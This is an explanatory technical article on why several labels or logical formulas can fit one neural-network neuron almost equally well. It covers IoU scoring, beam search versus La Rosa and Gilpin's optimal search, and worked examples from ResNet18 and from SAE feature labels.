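# When several explanations fit one neuron: near-tied formulas and labels, and what they mean for trusting a single one

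## What does it mean to explain a neuron, and when are two explanations nearly tied?

A neural network consists of layers of small units called *neurons*. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and returns a number, its *activation*. Training on examples, rather than written instructions, determines what each neuron responds to, so interpretability researchers study trained networks to try to work out what their parts do. For about a decade, one of their standard exercises has been to describe each neuron in a network, for example as responding to table lamps, bicycle wheels or people. To explain a neuron in this way is to name the property of the input that goes along with a high activation. This description is the neuron's *label*, and it may be a word, a logical formula or a phrase.

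Researchers normally publish only the top-scoring label for each neuron, so readers can't tell whether the next-best label scored almost as well or much worse.

### From activations to a best match

A neuron in a language model returns one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). A neuron in an image network usually returns a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. Researchers either reduce the grid to a single number, its mean or maximum, or stretch it to the size of the picture so that every pixel has an activation.

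To find out what a neuron's activations correlate with, researchers need inputs whose contents they already know. These inputs form the *probing dataset*, which can differ from the network's training data. Broden, a widely used probing dataset for images, combines several collections of annotated pictures. It covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. One pixel can have several annotations. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each of these is a *concept*, a human-understandable property that is present or absent at a given place.

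Activations vary continuously but annotations are yes or no, so most methods for images first convert each neuron's activations to yes or no with a threshold. They set the threshold so that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, over all locations in the probing dataset, lie above it. The neuron is said to "fire" at those locations and nowhere else. Because the threshold is relative to the neuron, every neuron fires at about the same share of locations, however strong or weak its responses are. An activation just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times higher. For some language networks, researchers instead count any activation above zero as firing, and some recent work looks at a middle range of activations rather than the top.

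With these pieces in place, nearly all methods take the same form. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as a single optimisation problem:

label of f = the concept c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the neuron, C the set of candidate concepts, D the probing dataset and sim a measure of similarity between where the neuron is active and where the concept is present. Yan and colleagues treat a concept as a function too, one that takes an input and returns the probability that the concept is present. f can also be a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of neurons, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent a layer's activations as a few active features out of many.

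They also point out that this is roughly machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. It therefore shares some of machine learning's familiar weaknesses. The search picks a label from a limited set of candidates, using one measure of fit on a finite sample, and the best label on that sample may not be the best in general. The formula also returns a top-scoring label even if every candidate fits poorly, and its output doesn't include how much better that label scored than the next one.

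### Single concepts, formulas, phrases

Later work built on the method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). They treated each neuron in an image network as an outline of one concept, scored it against every concept in Broden, and called it a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. They noted that one neuron might be a detector for several concepts but kept only the top-ranked label, which was reasonable for their purpose of counting how many different concepts a layer covers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes the procedure in two steps: collect every concept that passes the threshold, then assign the neuron the highest-scoring one, which discards the information about rivals collected in the first step.

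A human observer may prefer a different description from the automatic label. For one neuron in a scene-recognition network, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines", both of which fit stripes on a road.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the possible labels from single concepts to logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Its standard example is neuron 106 in a network trained to recognise scenes. The 2017 method labels this neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reaches 0.12, and one of ten concepts, which includes pitches, courts and baseball grounds and excludes football fields and railings, reaches 0.17. The neuron fires for sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the best single-word label available. Averaged over the layer, the best score rose from 0.059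 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. There are far too many possible formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used *beam search*, which keeps only the few best partial formulas at each step and can therefore miss the best complete one.

Labels in free language don't need a fixed list of concepts. For vision, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which learns from descriptions that people wrote for image regions. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such labels, restates MILAN as a search for the highest-scoring phrase. In that account, a phrase scores well if people would be likely to use it for the regions that activate this neuron and unlikely to use it for neurons in general.

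The starting point for language models is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, with the activations marked. GPT-4 wrote a short phrase as the neuron's label. A second copy of GPT-4, the "simulator", received only that phrase and predicted the neuron's activations on test excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

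In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI reported labels for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation.

This procedure fits the general form only loosely, which makes ties harder to find. Bau and colleagues scored every concept on their list, so anyone could look up the runner-up. A language model that writes one phrase produces no such ranking. Another phrase might have scored just as well, but someone would have to think of it and test it to find out.

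### Counting hits and extras

For formulas, and for single concepts before them, the usual measure of fit is *intersection over union*, or IoU. A location where the neuron fires and the label holds is a hit. An *extra* is a location where the label holds and the neuron is silent. Then

IoU = hits / (firing locations + extras)

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) break the measure down this way in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. It gives the same number as the textbook definition, the overlap of two regions divided by their union, because the union consists of all firing locations plus whatever the label adds outside them. A perfect label scores 1. Since the firing locations are the same for every label tried on a given neuron, the score depends only on the number of hits and extras, not on which locations the label hits.

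La Rosa and Gilpin give an example with six locations and three concepts, c1, c2 and c3. The neuron fires at locations 1, 2 and 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Hits | Extras | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | | | |
| c1 holds | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 2/5 |
| c2 holds | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | 2 | 1 | 2/4 |
| c3 holds | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 2/5 |

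Concept c1 accounts for the firing at locations 1 and 2, and c3 for the firing at 1 and 3. They differ at two of the three locations where the neuron fires, but both score 2/5. Concept c2 has the same hits as c1 but only one extra location, so it scores 2/4 and becomes the label.

Two explanations form an *exact tie* if they have the same score, as c1 and c3 do, and a *near-tie* if their scores differ by less than a stated tolerance. The *near-optimal set* contains every explanation in the search space whose score lies within the tolerance of the best one. In the example, this set contains only c2 at a tolerance of 0.05, but all three concepts at 0.15.

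So a count of rivals means little without a stated tolerance. Because real scores are low, a gap that looks small can be a large share of the best score. In the network that Mu and Andreas studied, the best single concept for a neuron scores 0.059 on average, and a gap of 0.01 is about a sixth of that. A tolerance set as a share of the best score applies more consistently across neurons.

The search space matters just as much. If the candidates in the example include formulas of two concepts, "c1 AND c2" scores highest, at 2/3, because it holds only at locations 1 and 2, both of which are firing locations. "c1 OR c3" holds at all three firing locations and two others, so it scores 3/5. With the tolerance at 0.15, the near-optimal set now consists of these two formulas and no longer includes c2, which previously scored highest. The two formulas' scores differ by about 0.07, but one requires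 both c1 and c2, while the other requires only c1 or c3.

### Several roles, or too little evidence

A neuron is *polysemantic* when it fires for several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

*Superposition* is when a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When each feature was rarely active, one network stored five features in two dimensions, though the features interfered with each other somewhat.

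Superposition and polysemanticity both describe the network, and people often treat them as the same thing. Superposition is one proposed cause of polysemanticity, and a natural one, since *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes the terms, and *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can leave some neurons polysemantic even when the network has more than enough neurons for its features.

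*Underdetermination* means that the available evidence fits two explanations that would differ on other inputs. It is a property of the evidence collected so far, so it can arise even when a neuron has one simple role.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on the scoring method for GPT-2 XL, in which a neuron activates only on "2000" but its label reads "2000 and 2001". The method scores a label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. The error in the label lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the random five. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this happens in about 0.5% of draws, and in the rest the wrong label can earn the same perfect score as the right one. On a test made half of "2000" and half of "2001", the wrong label would fail half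 the time.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the same difficulty underspecification and distinguishes it from overdetermination, where a network contains several mechanisms that would each suffice for the same behaviour. Searching the candidates more thoroughly does not always help. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In one with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true, they found many subnetworks that each performed the whole computation, and several valid interpretations of a single subnetwork. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes to a similar view of full-sized language models, where different groups of neurons can each be sufficient for an answer. These last two studies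 make it hard to assume that a unique explanation exists, but they concern groups of neurons and do not measure how often two labels tie on one neuron.

A near-tie may reflect how the neuron behaves or only the limits of our evidence. For example, c1 and c3 both score 2/5. The neuron may respond to both concepts, with each accounting for part of its firing, although its silence at locations 5 and 6, where both concepts hold, is evidence against this. Or it may respond to something else that is present at locations 1, 2 and 3 but was not annotated. Bau and colleagues warned that a concept missing from Broden cannot show up as a label. Six locations are too few to distinguish these possibilities, and the two scores would be the same either way.

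Which label is right may matter a great deal to someone who uses it. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to markings particular to one hospital. If most of the opacities in the probing images come from that hospital, both labels will fit, but a doctor who relies on the wrong one will be misled at other hospitals.

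## How can different formulas or labels fit one neuron almost equally well?

A tie is harmless if the two explanations hold in exactly the same places for every possible input, because nothing is lost by publishing only one. The tie between the two X-ray labels matters because they lead to different expectations at the next hospital. The scores look alike in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, a researcher has to work out how the tie came about and then ask whether any input, inside or outside the probing dataset, would make one explanation true and the other false.

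### One condition written in several ways

The simplest ties are between formulas that mean the same thing. Under the usual rules, a compositional explanation is built from left to right, starting with one concept and adding others with OR, AND or AND NOT, using each concept only once. Three given concepts can be arranged in six orders and joined by nine pairs of operators, which makes 54 formulas but only 23 different conditions. For example, "A OR B OR C" means the same in all six orders, and there are four ways to write "A and B but not C".

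Longer formulas have far more duplicates. The ten-concept formula that Mu and Andreas found for neuron 106 joins eight concepts with OR and then excludes two. Reordering the eight concepts or the two exclusions doesn't change the score, so this formula can be written in at least 80,640 ways.

Logically equivalent formulas give the same result on every input. They matter mainly when counting rival explanations, because a near-optimal set of a hundred formulas might contain only a few dozen distinct conditions. La Rosa and Gilpin had to handle them because duplicates would have wasted much of the running time of their search, which is guaranteed to find the best-scoring formula among those it allows. Their program numbers the concepts and, when an operator repeats, adds only a concept with a higher number, so it permits "3 OR 15 OR 18" but none of the other five orders. It also applies the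 distributive law, which makes "(A OR B) AND C" equal to "(A AND C) OR (B AND C)", and keeps a list of recently visited formulas to catch some of the duplicates that these rules miss.

### Concepts that never meet in the data

Other formulas differ in meaning but hold at the same locations throughout the probing dataset, usually because of an AND NOT. If no location counts as both cat and dog, "cat AND NOT dog" has the same hits and extras as "cat". La Rosa and Gilpin's program sets the score of such a formula to zero so that it can't become the label. But the program compares the excluded concept with the whole formula to its left, so it can still allow an exclusion that affects one part of that formula and not another.

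Their example is a formula from beam search:

(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room

"Ball pit" and "dining room" are scene labels, which apply to a whole picture and hence to every pixel in it. A reader would naturally conclude that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in a dining room. Yet the dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room. It does have pictures of dining rooms with flowers, so the exclusion affects flowers only. The optimal search returned a formula with the same score:

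(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

If somebody set up a ball pit in a dining room, the beam-search formula would predict silence and the other one firing.

La Rosa and Gilpin regard the second formula as the correct one and call part of the first "unverified". The second is less misleading because it attaches the exclusion to the only concept for which the data test it. But its prediction that the neuron would fire for a ball pit in a dining room is just as untested, and the neuron might well not fire. La Rosa and Gilpin have shown only that the data do not support excluding ball pits.

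The two formulas differ because the searches work differently. By its second step, beam search had built "ball pit OR flower", and because it can't revise an earlier step, it could apply a later exclusion only to the pair. The optimal search can reach both bracketings and is guaranteed to find the highest score, but that guarantee doesn't help choose between two formulas that both have it. According to its published pseudocode, the search replaces its current best formula only when a new one scores strictly higher, so in an exact tie it keeps whichever formula it reaches first.

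When the dataset does contain cases that only one of the formulas covers, the bracketing affects the score. For another neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" with an IoU of 0.036, and the optimal search returned "(white AND table) OR sink" with 0.040. The second formula covers sinks of every colour, and the dataset has enough non-white sinks to make the scores differ.

### Concepts that occur together

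Concepts that often appear together also produce near-ties. Suppose two labels disagree at m locations in the dataset and the neuron fires at N locations. We can turn one label into the other by changing it at those m locations, one at a time. Each change adds or removes one hit or one extra, which moves the IoU by at most 1/N, so the two scores can differ by at most m/N. If m is zero, as in the ball pit example, the tie is exact. If two concepts coincide almost everywhere in the dataset, their scores will be close for any neuron.

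Labels that disagree in many places can also have tied scores. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations. The object label "bed" covers 50 of them and 100 locations where the neuron is silent, so its score is 50/200, or 0.25. The scene label "bedroom" covers whole pictures, including the walls and the floor. It covers 70 of the firing locations and 180 silent ones, so its score is 70/280, which is also 0.25. The scores tie because "bedroom" catches more of the firing but also covers more silent locations. The labels still disagree about a bed in a furniture shop, which only "bed" covers, and a wardrobe in a bedroom, which only "bedroom" covers.

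How researchers prepare the activations adds to the difficulty. They stretch a coarse grid of activations to the size of the picture, so a region of firing centred on one object usually spills over onto neighbouring objects. Pixels in those objects then count as hits even if the neuron does not respond to them.

Colours can also produce near-ties. For one neuron in AlexNet, an older image network, La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search returned "(grey OR white) AND person" with a score of 0.0293, and beam search returned "(person AND NOT black) AND NOT brown" with 0.0287. The first formula requires certain colours and the second excludes others, but they pick out much the same pixels if most people in the pictures wear black, brown, grey or white. They differ on a red coat, which only the second formula includes. Both scores are below La Rosa and Gilpin's threshold of 0.04 for counting a neuron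 as interpretable.

### A last term that removes only a few extras

Many near-ties concern only the end of a formula. Suppose again that a neuron fires at 100 locations. The concept "house" hits 60 of them and has 100 extras. Among the extras are a few locations in pictures of two rare scenes, and none of the hits are. Excluding either scene therefore raises the score slightly:

| Formula | Hits | Extras | IoU |
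|---|---|---|---|
| house | 60 | 100 | 60/200 = 0.300 |
| house AND NOT first rare scene | 60 | 98 | 60/198 = 0.303 |
| house AND NOT second rare scene | 60 | 97 | 60/197 = 0.305 |

The third formula scores highest and becomes the label. A reader who sees only this formula will think the second rare scene is informative about the neuron, but its exclusion is based on just three locations. A slightly different set of pictures could easily have reversed the ranking. If the length limit leaves room for another concept, the search will exclude both scenes and reach 60/195, or 0.308. Otherwise, it can exclude only one.

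An exclusion that costs no hits always raises the score as long as it removes at least one extra. If it does cost hits, it still pays whenever

extras removed / hits lost > 1 / IoU

where IoU is the score before the exclusion. At 0.300 the exclusion has to remove more than 3.3 extras for each hit that it loses. Taking out four extras and one hit gives 59/196, or 0.301, which is a gain, while three extras and one hit gives 59/197, which is a small loss.

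The corresponding rule for OR is that a further concept raises the score if

new hits / new extras > IoU

Ties are therefore more likely when the score is low. At 0.300, a new concept needs about one hit for every three extras. At 0.06, close to the average for single concepts in the network that Mu and Andreas studied, one hit for every 16 extras is enough. A concept can then be added to the formula even if the neuron doesn't respond to it almost anywhere it appears, and with over a thousand concepts to choose from, several will often work about equally well. La Rosa and Gilpin report that their search slows down badly on neurons that score below 0.04, because no combination stands out from the rest.

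They also identify AND NOT as the operator that most affects the later stages of the search. Since most concepts never overlap, an exclusion can be added to almost any formula. For example, the search can try excluding each colour in turn from the formulas it has found so far.

An exclusion can also reflect how the neuron behaves rather than an accident of the data. In the sample of neurons that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand, ten responded to a special case of a concept, and they give "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" as an example. If much of the water in the pictures is blue and the neuron does not respond to it, "NOT blue" correctly removes many locations that "water OR river" would include. The formula looks the same in both cases, but readers could tell them apart if researchers printed the score with and without the last term, or the number of locations that the term removes.

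### Four pairs from one network

ResNet18 is the scene-recognition network that Mu and Andreas also studied. In an appendix, La Rosa and Gilpin print pairs of formulas for the first nine of its neurons on which the two searches disagreed. In five of the pairs the scores nearly or exactly coincide. Four of the five are:

| Neuron | Optimal search | IoU | Beam search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 |
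| 70 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 | (bed OR ball pit) OR pillow | 0.0610 |
| 41 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 |
| 91 | (pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent | 0.0611 | (pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky | 0.0611 |

Each pair contains the best-scoring formula from each of two searches. Other formulas may score just as close to the best, but we can't tell from these pairs how often that happens.

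Neuron 45 is a real case similar to the invented "house" example. Both formulas describe houses and roofs, and each uses its remaining concept to exclude one scene. They disagree about the walls of a house in a picture of an outdoor garage or of a manufactured home, and their scores differ by less than 0.1%. Summarising the neuron as "houses and roofs" would lose very little.

For neuron 91, the two formulas use the same concepts and disagree only at locations marked as both tent and sky. "Pasture" is a scene label, so it covers the sky in the picture as well as the grass, and excluding sky removes that part. A tent is an object with its own outline, so annotators had little reason to mark the same pixel as both tent and sky. The tie therefore has the same source as the one between ball pits and dining rooms, but it is much less serious, because a dining room could easily contain a ball pit,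 while a pixel showing both tent and sky would require something like a transparent tent. The two formulas mean nearly the same thing if one reads the beam-search formula as a statement about locations, and not as "tents in pictures without any sky."

The appendix contains two more ties of this kind. One is on neuron 92 of ResNet18, with "highway" and "bridge" in place of "pasture" and "tent". The other is on a neuron of DenseNet161, a larger image network, with "harbour" and "hay". Sky is the excluded concept in both.

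Both formulas for neuron 70 include beds and ball pits. The optimal search's formula excludes brown beds, while beam search's adds pillows. Pillows mostly lie on beds, so this looks like a tie between concepts that occur together, combined with an exclusion that removes a few extras. But the formulas differ in meaning, because a brown bed or a pillow on a sofa satisfies only the beam-search formula. Both are common in photographs, and in either case someone who relied on the published label would expect an activation that conflicts with one of the formulas.

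Neuron 41 shows the largest change of meaning, although its two scores differ by only about half a per cent. Both formulas include the butcher's shop. One expects to see meat in a butcher's shop, so that part of the difference again comes from things that occur together. The rest is harder to explain, because pink mountains and rubble have little to do with each other or with meat. Both may be substitutes for a property that the annotators did not mark, perhaps a rough, reddish surface. Mu and Andreas describe a clearer case, in which a neuron that responds to vertical rails has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Their data have no annotation for vertical rails. When the right concept is missing from the list, several unrelated objects can take its place about equally well. Alternatively, neuron 41 may have several roles, with each formula capturing some of them, and the two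 scores are compatible with either explanation.

### Phrases that fit the same excerpts

Natural-language labels raise the same problems, and there is no formal language for checking whether two labels are equivalent. For SAE features, as for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model usually writes the label by summarising the top excerpts. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that this describes the excerpts rather than the feature. Ties arise because the excerpts usually have many things in common. If they all contain one word, they also share that word's grammatical class and very often a topic. Any label that is true of all the excerpts fits them equally well.

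Sometimes the competing phrases are paraphrases. For one feature, Meng and colleagues record the labels "gu- prefix" and "Gu followed by letters or syllables", which would lead most readers to expect the same activations. This is like writing one formula in two orders. We can use logic to check whether two formulas are equivalent, but someone has to judge whether two phrases are. Meng and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a new label agrees with the one in Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and their labels. They add that agreement doesn't prove a label correct, since the Neuronpedia labels come from activation examples.

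Another of their pairs is "forever" and the broader "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Both labels fit any excerpt that contains "forever", but only the broader one predicts activation on a sentence about a permanent settlement or an eternal flame.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, that could be labelled by a word, its grammatical class or its topic. One label is about film titles that contain the word "Hates", and the other is about third-person singular verbs. An invented title such as "She Hates Paris" fits both, and would also fit "film titles" or "expressions of dislike".

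Such a tie is more likely to survive when the broader property is rare in ordinary text. The scoring method for GPT-2 XL can expose a label as too broad mainly through its five random excerpts. Nearly every passage of English has a verb in the third person singular, so a label that predicts activation on all such verbs will fail on those excerpts. But if only one excerpt in a hundred mentions a film title, about 95% of tests will have none among the random five, and the broader label "film titles" will go unnoticed, as "2000 and 2001" did.

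Some rival labels overlap without one being a broader version of the other. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that a human labeled as verbs connected with the body. An automatic label for the same feature is physical actions and states that involve force or effort. Based on the top activations, the paper proposes a third label, verbs that take a body part as one of their arguments. "She clenched her fist" fits all three. "She hauled the crate" fits the label about force but has no body part as an argument, while "she closed her eyes" has one but takes little effort. The labels overlap because people mostly describe bodily effort with verbs and body parts in the same sentence.

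More finely divided features may make it harder to find the right level of generality for a label. *FADE* (2025) compared how well labels matched their features in two sets of SAE features for the same language model, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. The labels for the larger set were no better. The paper suggests that the larger set splits concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the labelling model to capture the precise concept. That would fit the examples above, since a label for the general concept remains true of every top excerpt after the feature has narrowed to a special case. However, the comparison does not test this hypothesis directly.

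A feature of the language model Gemma 2 9B shows how much a label's level of generality can matter. Its Neuronpedia label says it responds to programming syntax, especially in web development. The label from He and colleagues' method names the Dart programming language and some of its libraries. An excerpt of Dart code fits both labels. The researchers had a language model write new text to match each label, then measured the feature's activation on that text. It was 135.54 on the text about Dart, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.589, and 0 on the text about an HTML template.

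He and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, and it uses one text for each label. That is still enough to refute the broader label as worded, because a text that plainly fits it did not activate the feature. It is weaker evidence for the narrower label, because text about Dart would also activate a feature that responds to Dart and two or three similar languages, or one that responds only to the name of a particular library mentioned in the text. Each label's score is the highest activation its texts produce, so a label that is too narrow can score as well as the right one.

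## How often does the search for formulas meet near-ties?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of all the formulas that score close to the best one for a neuron. The nearest evidence comes from La Rosa and Gilpin, who ran beam search and their own optimal search on the same neurons. The two searches often returned different formulas with similar scores. This gives a minimum for how common near-ties are, but not the number of rival formulas.

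### Fifteen billion formulas

The most demanding setting in the comparison uses the 1,198 concepts in Broden, three connectives (OR, AND and AND NOT) and at most three concepts per formula. Since no concept can appear twice in a formula, the number of formulas is

1,198 + (3 × 1,198 × 1,197) + (9 × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰

The terms count formulas of one, two and three concepts, and three-concept formulas make up almost the whole total. Allowing a fourth concept would multiply the total by about 3,600. Removing logical duplicates leaves about 6.6 billion conditions with three concepts.

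La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours, at an optimistic 0.005 seconds each. That is a mistake, because scoring 15 billion formulas at that rate would take about 21,000 hours, or two and a half years. They seem to have multiplied 0.005 seconds by the number of elementary operations, which they put at 2.8 × 10¹⁴, instead of by the number of formulas. But their plain beam search takes about 0.11 seconds per formula, and at that speed scoring every formula would take 54 years for each of the 512 neurons in the ResNet18 layer they studied.

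We can't tell from the number of formulas alone how many score close to the best one. With billions of formulas and scores that rarely exceed 0.2, many must have nearly equal scores, but most of those scores could be near zero.

### What beam search leaves out

Beam search avoids the problem by scoring only a tiny part of the space. With a beam of five, as in La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison, it works like this:

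1. Score every single concept and keep the best five.
2. Join each of the five to every other concept with each connective, score the results and keep the best five.
3. Add a third concept in the same way and report the formula with the highest score.

Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step and extended them to at most ten concepts. In the comparison, beam search scored about 54,000 formulas for each neuron of ResNet18, roughly one in every 290,000 possible formulas.

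The second step is the weak one, because a pair of concepts can score badly by itself and still be the start of the best formula. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations, 40 of them on dining-room tables and 35 on dining-room chairs. It is silent at 400 other table locations and 400 other chair locations, and 60 in each group of 400 are in dining rooms.

| Formula | Hits | Extras | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
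| table OR chair | 75 | 800 | 0.083 |
| table AND dining room | 40 | 60 | 0.250 |
| (table AND dining room) OR chair | 75 | 460 | 0.134 |
| (table OR chair) AND dining room | 75 | 120 | 0.341 |

The last formula is the best, but beam search can only reach it through "table OR chair". If five other pairs score above 0.083, the search drops that pair permanently. It will probably keep "table AND dining room", but adding "OR chair" to this formula would include chairs from every kind of room. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern occurs in neuron 56 of ResNet18. Its best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", which scores 0.0508, while beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", which scores 0.0451.

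Near-ties can therefore affect the label well before the end of the search. If the fifth and sixth pairs have almost the same score, changing a few pictures in the dataset could swap them, and the final formula might then contain different concepts.

A faster beam search can still miss the best formula. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, estimated each formula's score in advance and computed the exact score only for promising candidates. This reduced exact scores from about 40,000 per neuron to about 130, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes. They proved that the method finds the best formula among those the beam can reach, but this is the same limited set that the slower search could reach. A wider beam would reach more formulas but still couldn't guarantee finding the best one.

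Beam search produces some runners-up, because its last step ranks thousands of complete formulas. Researchers could print the best five without any further search. Many of these would probably share their first two concepts and differ only in the last, so researchers would see some near-ties but miss those between formulas that start differently.

### A search with a guarantee

The optimal search, which La Rosa and Gilpin first released in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses upper bounds on scores to cover the whole space of formulas without scoring most of them. For example, nearly 13 million formulas begin with the concept "sky". If simple arithmetic shows that none of these can score above 0.05, and the search has already found another formula that scores 0.06, it can discard them all at once.

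The arithmetic starts from the hits and extras of each concept. La Rosa and Gilpin split both counts into locations with exactly one annotation and locations with several. Where a location has only one annotation, two different concepts can't both hold, so the effect of each connective is exact:

- OR adds the two concepts' counts together.
- AND leaves nothing.
- AND NOT leaves the count of the left-hand side unchanged.

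Locations with several annotations are harder, because the counts give only a range for the overlap between two concepts. If a neuron fires at 100 such locations, and concept A covers 70 of them and concept B covers 60, then "A AND B" has between 30 and 60 hits there.

La Rosa and Gilpin work through "dog OR white" in their conference slides. At locations with one annotation, "dog" has no hits and one extra, and "white" has one hit and one extra, which gives exactly one hit and two extras for the formula. At locations with several annotations, each concept has two hits and one extra. If these coincide, the formula gains two hits and one extra, and if they are all separate it gains four hits and two extras. Suppose the neuron fires at six locations in all. The lower bound combines the fewest hits with the most extras:

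(1 + 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.30

The upper bound combines the most hits with the fewest extras:

(1 + 4) / (6 + 2 + 1) = 0.56

No real formula has to reach the upper bound. It only has to be impossible for the true score to exceed it.

The search also needs bounds on every formula that a partial formula could become. If one more concept can be added with OR, the formula can gain at most as many hits in a picture as the best concept for that picture has, and its total hits can't exceed the number of firing locations. AND can't add hits, but it might remove every extra. When several connectives are possible, the upper bound uses the most hits and the fewest extras that any of them allows. This is very optimistic, since the connective that adds the hits may not be the one that removes the extras.

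The lower bounds supply a threshold. In another example from the slides, four starting concepts have these bounds on the scores that formulas beginning with them can reach:

| Starting concept | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| C2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| C3 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Cm | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The threshold is 0.31, the highest of the lower bounds. All four upper bounds exceed it, so the search discards nothing yet. But if the search later scores a complete formula at 0.65, the threshold rises to 0.65, and the search discards Cm and every formula that begins with it.

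The search always works on the partial formula with the highest upper bound. It first makes a quick estimate from totals over the whole dataset, then a slower, tighter one picture by picture. If the formula still looks promising, the search extends it with each possible concept in turn and adds the new formulas to the queue. For ResNet18, it made about 128 million estimates per neuron and extended about 350,000 partial formulas, but computed only 47 exact scores. This took 96 minutes on average, about as long as the plain beam search.

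The bounds guarantee that the search finds the best formula. Every partial formula leading to it has an upper bound at least as high as the best score, and the threshold never exceeds that score. The search therefore never discards these partial formulas, and it continues until the queue is empty.

The guarantee holds only under the rules for building formulas. "(table AND dining room) OR (desk AND office)" is excluded because it isn't built from left to right, and with four concepts it is also too long. The connectives must also never make a formula true where both of its parts are false. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that earlier work on compositional explanations implicitly made the same assumptions.

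### Where the two searches disagree

La Rosa and Gilpin ran both searches with Broden on the last convolutional layer of three scene-recognition networks:

| | ResNet18 | AlexNet | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on which the searches differ | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| Of these: different concepts and scores | 76% | 93% | 73% |
| Of these: same concepts, different scores | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Of these: same score, concepts connected differently | 17% | 2% | 27% |
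| Mean IoU where they differ, beam search | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mean IoU where they differ, optimal search | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

Beam search therefore finds the best formula for most neurons, and where it fails, its formula scores on average only about 5 or 6% below the best. These failures matter more to someone who reads the formula than to someone who cares only about the score, because when the searches return different formulas, those formulas usually contain different concepts.

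Multiplying the first row by the fourth gives the share of all neurons with a proven exact tie between two differently connected formulas. It is about 1.5% in ResNet18, 0.5% in AlexNet and 10.5% in DenseNet161. The ball pit formulas are one such tie. La Rosa and Gilpin don't explain why DenseNet161 has so many more.

The figure for DenseNet161 also depends on which activations count as firing. La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on a sample of 50 neurons, using a wider range of high activations. The searches differed on 33% of them, and only 6% of those cases were exact ties, or about 2% of the sample. That could be a single neuron, so the fall from 10.5% is weak evidence. Their slides also include a fourth network, EfficientViT, where the searches differed on 26% of neurons and 8% of those cases were exact ties, again about 2% of the total.

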